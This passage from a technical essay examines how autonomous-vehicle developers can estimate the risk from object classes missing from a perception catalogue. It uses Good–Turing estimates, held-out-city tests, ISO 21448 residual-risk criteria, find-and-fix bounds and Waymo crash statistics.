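| Encounters used for the catalogue | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Singletons | 14 | 4 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.047% | 0.013% |
| Predicted new-class encounters in the other 10,000 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Actual new-class encounters | 5 | 200 |

The estimate passes the random-split test because the catalogue already includes data from all four cities. That test correctly shows that the estimate works for more driving in the same places. When a whole city is held out, the prediction is too low by a factor of 150. This error can't be detected from the log, because three thoroughly covered cities produce few singletons (classes seen only once), whatever the fourth contains.

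The same thing has happened with real data in another field. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) used measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to test a model that predicts forest biomass from satellite and climate data. The model explained 53% of the variation in biomass when a random tenth of the locations was held out each time, but 14% when whole regions were held out. In the second case, its typical error was barely lower than that of guessing the average everywhere.

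Ploton and colleagues also tested their biomass model at one location at a time, excluding all training data within a chosen distance of it. The share of variation explained fell from 50% with no exclusion to about 15% at 50 kilometres and almost nothing beyond 100. A developer could apply the same method to unseen classes by excluding all training data within one mile of a test street, then five, then 20. The distance at which the share of new-class encounters stops rising shows how far apart places must be to count as independent.

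*Localization Is All You Evaluate* suggests that much of the drop in a model's score at new locations can come from changing streets, even within the same city. One mapping model's score on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2 when the test used different streets in the same cities, and to 21.4 when it used different districts or cities. The pattern may differ for object classes, so developers should test on new streets and in new districts or cities.

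A comparison of predicted and observed counts has to allow for chance. Suppose 10 million encounters from earlier months include 400 classes seen only once, which predicts 40 encounters with new classes in the next million. If encounters are independent and about 200 classes were seen twice, the count should fall between about 26 and 54 in 95% of cases. Clustering within trips would widen the range. If the developer finds 90, either the roads or the driving changed. The developer could tell whether time or place is responsible by holding out later months in the old cities and, separately, the same months in a new city.

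The test is weak when the predicted number of encounters is small. If the developer predicts one new-class encounter in the held-out data, chance alone could easily produce up to three. If the true rate were three times as high, the data would still contain three or fewer encounters, and so pass the test, about 65% of the time.

If the pooled estimate fails the test on held-out cities, the developer should stop using it for places without data. The share of encounters in each held-out city that involve new classes is a better guide, although four cities give only four such figures. To get a more reliable figure for a fifth city, the developer has to drive there with the catalogue fixed. The fresh-sample limit is then also valid for that city, as long as the trips are independent and the city's roads stay the same.

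## Turning a novelty rate into a safety claim

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously. An object outside the catalogue that the vehicle handles badly belongs to the unknown, hazardous area. Reichenbächer and colleagues quote the standard as requiring the developer to show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk in this area (the risk left after all safety measures) meets the acceptance criteria. They also note that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly it can end, so neither a count of missing classes nor the missing mass can satisfy the requirement alone.

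The developer chooses the acceptance criterion and has to justify it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the principles that the standard offers for this choice. One is that the system must prevent more harm than it causes, and another is that it must be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use. The standard sets no minimum confidence level, and its example uses 67%. Raising that to 99% would take roughly four times as much driving, so two developers could both claim to meet the standard with very different amounts of evidence.

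### Harm per mile

The calculation that connects unseen classes with risk is short:

harm per mile = novelty rate × h.

The novelty rate is the number of encounters per mile with classes outside the catalogue. The harm probability, h, is the chance that such an encounter ends in harm. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of harmful encounters per mile. An example in ISO 21448 uses another form of this calculation for collisions with objects that a vehicle detects too late or not at all. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, such a collision can happen only if an object is there, so its expected rate is the frequency of objects multiplied by the chance that the vehicle fails to detect one in time.

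For deaths, a natural benchmark is the current US rate. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gives an early estimate of 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026 in its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

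Suppose a developer decides that new classes may cause at most 1% as many deaths per mile as all causes together do now. That allows one death per 9.8 billion miles. The acceptable novelty rate then depends entirely on h:

| Chance that an encounter with a new class kills someone (h) | Highest acceptable novelty rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One per 98 million miles |
| 1 in 1,000 | One per 9.8 million miles |
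| 1 in 10,000 | One per 980,000 miles |
| 1 in 100,000 | One per 98,000 miles |
| 1 in 1 million | One per 9,800 miles |

The invented log of 20 loose objects gave an estimate of one new class every 133 miles. A vehicle on those roads would meet the criterion only if h were below about 1 in 74 million.

Because the standard requires a level of confidence, the developer should multiply upper confidence limits rather than best estimates. If each of the two limits holds with 97.5% confidence, their product is an upper limit with at least 95% confidence, because the chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%.

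Suppose a fleet freezes its catalogue of known classes, drives 100 million miles and has 1,000 encounters with new classes, none of them fatal. The upper limits are then about 1.06 encounters per 100,000 miles for the novelty rate and 0.37% for h, the chance that an encounter is fatal. Counting one death per fatal encounter, their product is 3.9 deaths per 100 million miles. Calculating the limit directly from zero deaths in 100 million miles gives a smaller upper limit of 3.0. Estimating the two factors separately gains nothing when both come from the same driving, because the number of encounters cancels out when they are multiplied.

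The product can give a much lower bound when h comes from separate evidence. If the developer staged 36,900 encounters with unfamiliar objects on a test track and in simulation, and none would have killed anyone, h would be at most 1 in 10,000. The product would fall to about 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. This would hold only if the staged objects were a fair sample of the missing ones, which nobody can draw without a list of the missing classes.

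### Why the harm probability is hard to know

A vehicle can avoid an object without classifying it. If a laser scan shows something solid in the lane, the planning software can brake or steer around it, whether it is a sofa or a canoe. This is enough for many unfamiliar objects, but it fails when the sensors barely detect the object, when the object's shape or movement causes the software to misjudge it, or when the object does not look like an obstacle.

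*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes real incidents of each kind. Robotaxis dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along a street. One following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. These incidents show how the generic response can fail, but estimating h also requires a count of the unfamiliar objects that robotaxis handled correctly.

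The value of h may depend almost entirely on a few such failures. Suppose 99% of encounters with new classes involve objects that the vehicle treats as obstacles, with a 1 in 1 million chance of a death, and 1% involve objects that it mishandles, with a 1 in 100 chance. The average chance is then about 1 in 9,900, and the 1% accounts for 99% of the deaths. A sample of 100 encounters has a 37% chance of including no mishandled objects, in which case the estimate of h would be about a hundred times too low.

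Developers can also calculate h by multiplying the probabilities of smaller steps. In ISO 21448, these are the chances that hazardous behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone, that nobody can then prevent the harm, and that the harm is severe. For example, if a vehicle mishandles 1 in 20 unfamiliar objects, 1 in 10 of those errors leads to an unavoidable impact, and 1 in 50 such impacts kills someone, h is 1 in 10,000. If all three guesses were too low by a factor of three, the true value would be 27 times as high. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this kind of decomposition gives no confidence levels for the individual terms. The terms can also depend on the vehicle, because an automated vehicle influences which situations it gets into.

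Redundant sensors should lower h, but how much depends on how often they fail together. If a camera system and a laser system each miss 1% of unfamiliar objects, and their misses are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. If the laser system instead misses one in ten of the objects that the camera system misses, both miss 1 in 1,000. Betschinske and colleagues say that developers must analyse such shared failures before counting redundancy towards a safety claim. Unfamiliar objects are a likely cause of shared failures. For example, a thin wire is hard for both systems to detect.

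Remote assistance, which Waymo provides for challenging or uncommon situations, is another fallback. It helps when the system detects high uncertainty and the vehicle has time to wait, but not when a detector labels a heavy metal object as trash with high confidence, or when the object appears two seconds before impact.

Waiting can also do harm. Koopman and Widen report that robotaxis interfered with San Francisco's emergency responders in at least 55 incidents, a total that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that the resulting delays injured anyone, but a stopped vehicle can hold up a fire engine without colliding with it. Koopman and Widen also describe a group of robotaxis that got stuck when a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile phone network. Remote agents may therefore be least available during an earthquake or a storm, when unusual objects are most common.

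### Learning from earlier first encounters

Every class in the catalogue was once new to the fleet, so the log records how vehicles handled unfamiliar objects. If a fleet has met 2,000 classes and four of the first encounters injured someone, a simple estimate of h for injuries is 0.2%.

This estimate wrongly gives boxes and cones the same weight as rare objects. A fleet meets the most common classes in its first few days, and its designers probably prepared for them. The classes still missing are more like the singletons. The leave-one-out reasoning behind Good–Turing suggests a better estimate, which is the number of singletons whose only encounter ended in harm, divided by n, the total number of encounters.

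Dividing the number of singletons that caused harm by n estimates the missing mass multiplied by h in one step. A class with probability p and harm probability h is a harmful singleton with probability n·p·h·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all classes gives the expected rate of harm per encounter from classes still missing after n − 1 encounters. Each class is weighted by its own h, so the estimate works even if rarer classes tend to be more dangerous. If a log of 10 million encounters has 400 singletons, two of which involved an injury, the estimate is one injury from a new class per 5 million encounters. With only two injuries, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

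The estimate also assumes that future vehicles will respond as the logged vehicles did, but a fleet may have encountered its 400 singletons over five years and dozens of software versions. If a safety driver took over before the vehicle reached a fallen ladder, the log records no harm, and the analyst has to simulate what the software would have done. That simulation needs a realistic model of how the sensors detect an object that the fleet has encountered only once.

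Incomplete recording does not always bias the product of h and the novelty rate. Suppose a fleet saves every harmful encounter but only a quarter of the harmless ones. The estimate of h will be about four times too high, but the novelty rate will be about four times too low, so their product will be right. It will be wrong only if the developer multiplies h from this log by a novelty rate from a more complete one.

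Deaths are too rare to give a useful limit on h. If 1,000 first encounters killed nobody, the rule of three limits h to 0.3%, and at that value the novelty rate in the table above can be no more than about one per 29 million miles. Developers can instead count injuries, impacts or emergency braking and multiply by the usual share of such events that are fatal. That share comes from ordinary traffic, where most drivers brake for an object, so it may be too low for a vehicle that fails to see the object and hits it at full speed.

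### Finding and fixing

Suppose a developer successfully repairs the vehicle's response to each class as soon as the fleet meets it. The only remaining risk from object classes then comes from those the fleet has not yet met, so the risk falls in proportion to the missing mass. Each class can cause harm only at its first encounter. With 1,000 classes and an h of 1 in 1,000, these encounters would cause about one death over the fleet's whole life. The number of deaths is higher in practice, because vehicles can meet the same class many times before the next software release.

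Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield proved a parallel result for software in 1996. They considered a program that starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at its own constant rate. If developers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, the expected failure rate after operating time t is at most

N/(et).

This is the upper bound K/(en) on the expected missing mass, with faults in place of classes and time in place of encounters. Using it doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes trouble.

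For example, suppose the vehicle would at first mishandle 1,000 classes of object, and one in 1,000 of these failures would kill someone. After 300 million miles of find-and-fix, the limit is one failure per 815,000 miles and one death per 815 million miles, or about 12% of the current US rate. Reaching 1% of the US rate would take 3.6 billion miles. If the vehicle mishandled 100,000 classes, the number of surprise types in the worse of Koopman's two worlds, reaching either level would take 100 times as much driving.

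But the developer does not know N, and the limit applies to the average over many possible fleets. From the average alone, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that a particular fleet's failure rate is below 20 times the limit. A developer who needs a tighter limit has to measure the remaining rate in a fresh sample.

Repairs may also fail, but this weakens the argument only slightly as long as the developer notices the failures. If each attempt has a chance q of leaving the fault unchanged, and the developer tries again after every further failure, the limit rises to N/(e(1 − q)t). The limit is only 11% higher when 10% of repairs fail, and it doubles when half fail.

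A failed repair is far worse if nobody notices it. Suppose a fleet originally had one dangerous surprise per million miles, and its developer has since found the classes that cause 98% of these surprises. Perfect repairs would leave 0.02 surprises per million miles. If the repairs failed for classes that cause a tenth of the known surprises, the rate would be 0.118, nearly six times as high. The Good–Turing estimate would not include these failures, because those classes are already in the catalogue. The developer therefore has to test each repair, for instance by replaying recordings of the original encounter and staging new encounters.

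A repair can create a new fault. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, gives the example of one bad firewall rule that took down much of the internet in July 2019. Retraining a neural network on canoes changes parameters that it also uses to recognise pedestrians, so each release needs fresh tests on familiar classes too. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit does not account for faults introduced by repairs.

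Find-and-fix can start before anyone is hurt. Poddey and colleagues recommend monitors that check the assumptions made during development and raise an alarm when they no longer hold, so that a minor incident can prompt a repair. However, the formal test in ISO 21448 does not fit well with find-and-fix. In the version that Betschinske and colleagues describe, the vehicle must drive a set distance without any hazardous behaviour. If it fails, the developer modifies it if necessary and starts a new test. Although the earlier miles helped the developer find the problem, they do not count towards the test of the repaired vehicle.

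### Counting crashes instead of classes

A developer can avoid h, the catalogue and questions about classes by counting crashes per mile driven. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety this way. Their best-known answer, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports, is 275 million miles without a death. That would show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the US figure they used. The distance follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

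At the rate for early 2026, the distance is 294 million miles. It rises to 465 million if the vehicles kill one person along the way, and to 617 million if they kill two. These distances would show only that the vehicles are no worse than current driving.

Measuring the death rate to within about 20% takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of billions of miles from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo because they assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism does not apply to the 275 million mile figure, which is calculated from the exact chance of seeing no deaths.

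The 400-year figure also depends on the size of the fleet. In an exchange in Chambers's post, the software researcher Derek Jones calls the figure "silly" and calculates that 100,000 vehicles driving one hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers. Using 100,000 vehicles to collect the evidence would mean allowing them on the roads before that question was answered.

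Fleets have since covered distances that were far off in 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
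|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. At the current US rate, we would expect only 2.8 deaths in 271.3 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet because it includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

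### The case for ignoring unseen classes

Crash totals already include the harm from unfamiliar objects. If a robotaxi hit a canoe and seriously injured someone, the crash would count even if no one had defined a class for canoes. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate from all causes is one per 35 million miles. Objects from new classes cannot cause more of these crashes than all causes combined, so the same limit applies to them. An analyst who has this limit can argue that estimating the missing mass adds nothing.

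Waymo makes a similar argument about difficult situations in general. It says its vehicles' crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if the vehicles could not handle many of the challenges that people meet in a lifetime of driving. The breakdown by crash type offers some support for applying this argument to objects. Hitting fallen cargo with no other road user involved would normally count as a single-vehicle crash. Waymo had two single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury, compared with 72 predicted by the benchmark, and none in which an airbag deployed, compared with 54 predicted.

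A limit on the total crash rate, based on a count of crashes, holds even if the unseen classes are rare. As long as the roads and the software stay the same, it doesn't matter whether the danger comes from ten classes or ten million. Having many rare classes does make it slower to find and fix the problems they cause.

A smaller gap is that Waymo, to match police records, counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. The comparison would leave out a driver who swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a tree, or a patient in a delayed ambulance. It does include collisions with a robotaxi that has stopped in the road.

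### New cities, new software and the first release

The strongest reply is that the roads and the software change. The record covers five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Analysts also point to Waymo's reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). But Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, is preparing driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and plans to start in London, Munich and Singapore. It is also testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

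A change of city can invalidate an estimate of the missing mass as easily as it can invalidate a crash record, because neither includes the new city's local classes. But a developer can measure the missing mass again much sooner. If vehicles in the new city meet a new class once every 100,000 miles, test vehicles with human drivers will have about 100 such encounters in 10 million miles. At the current US rate, the same distance would bring 0.1 deaths on average, so a death count would be almost useless.

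The two kinds of evidence work better together, because the crash record gives an upper limit on harm and the novelty rate shows how to adjust that limit for new roads. Suppose reviewers found that none of Waymo's roughly three serious crashes involved a new class. The 95% upper limit on serious crashes caused by new classes would then be 0.011 per million miles. If test vehicles in another city met new classes ten times as often per mile, and h stayed the same, the limit there would be 0.11 per million miles, about half of Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. The developer would still have to show that h stayed the same, which is doubtful if the new city's unfamiliar objects are, for instance, ridges of ice.

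Changes in software raise a similar problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few crashes for a comparison, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Chambers holds that every changed line of code or neural network parameter invalidates a claim based on safe operation. That is too strict, since large reductions in crashes across many releases would be a strange coincidence if nothing carried over from one release to the next. But Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting values measured on an earlier system, and they warn that small changes can shift a system's behaviour considerably. The novelty rate has an advantage here because it depends on the roads and the catalogue, so a new release changes h but not the rate.

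The crash record cannot support a vehicle's first release, because the vehicle has not yet driven the miles. Strigini compares this with aviation, where most large airliners turn out to have low accident rates but the regulator has to judge in advance whether a new type will be an exception. Waymo bases release decisions on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and uses the crash record afterwards to check that process. Part of its evidence is a simulation of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations include only situations that have killed people with a human at the wheel, so they would not reveal an object that people handle easily but software does not.

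Strigini and his colleagues argue that how much driving adds to a safety claim depends on what the developer could justify beforehand. Suppose the evidence before release makes it 90% likely that a vehicle's death rate is a tenth of the US rate, and 10% likely that it is ten times the US rate. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance of the bad case falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If the bad case were only twice the US rate, it would fall to about 6%. In this example, 30 million miles nearly rule out a death rate ten times the US rate, but not one twice the US rate. Evidence about unseen classes is most useful here for setting the initial probabilities.

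### Forecasting before release

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this task "uncertainty forecasting", which means estimating how much uncertainty exists now and how much will appear later. They use "ontological uncertainty" for ignorance of something relevant that a model leaves out altogether, as when a perception system with classes only for cars and pedestrians meets something else. They see a use for forecasting in release decisions, where a developer could argue that the ontological uncertainty is low enough.

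Gansch and Adee's example shows where an estimate of the missing mass would fit. In it, cars make up 60% of objects, pedestrians 30% and unknown objects 10%, and the perception system reports nothing for at least 70% of the unknown objects. At least 7% of all objects are therefore both unknown and unreported. They assume the 10% for illustration and do not explain how to measure it. Good–Turing or a fresh sample could provide an estimate for object types, but that estimate would leave out other things a model can lack, such as unfamiliar behaviour or combinations of familiar objects.

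They expect observing vehicles in use and extending the models to help more than designing vehicles to tolerate what their developers never thought of. This favours find-and-fix, which makes a forecast even more necessary because the developer has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable at the start.

Betschinske and colleagues are more cautious about what can replace driving. They assess ten ways to reduce the test distance that ISO 21448 would otherwise require, including simulation, redundancy and statistical methods that use prior knowledge. They find shortcomings or missing steps in all ten and conclude that none can fully replace field testing. Multiplying a novelty rate by h is an example of one of the approaches they rate more highly, which splits hazardous behaviour into a trigger and a response. This approach reduces the driving needed if the trigger is much more frequent than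 the harm and the developer can measure the response separately. For unseen classes, the trigger is easy enough to count, but no one has shown how to measure the response to objects that are not on any list.

One of the other approaches could speed up the counting by having test vehicles spend more time where and when unusual objects are likely, such as near recycling centres or on moving days. The analyst could then weight each encounter to match ordinary driving, as for curated recordings. Betschinske and colleagues found no published field test that uses such weights, and think they would be hard to calculate because so many features describe a route.

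Developers will release vehicles before the statistics are complete. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that vehicles able to drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. The usual calculation would require far more testing than anyone could carry out, so part of the evidence has to come after release. Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that developers can reduce the risk from an open world but never eliminate it. If monitoring shows that they underestimated the risk, they should reassess it and update the vehicles, and in severe cases take the fleet off the road until they have solved the problem.

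The novelty rate can give such monitoring an early threshold. Suppose a safety case is based on one encounter with a new class per million miles. The fleet should then have about five in its first 5 million miles in a new city. At that rate, 12 or more would happen by chance only about once in 200 times, so if the fleet has 12, the developer has reason to stop expanding and find out why. The crash record would probably show nothing unusual by then, because at the current US traffic death rate, only 0.05 deaths would be expected in 5 million miles.
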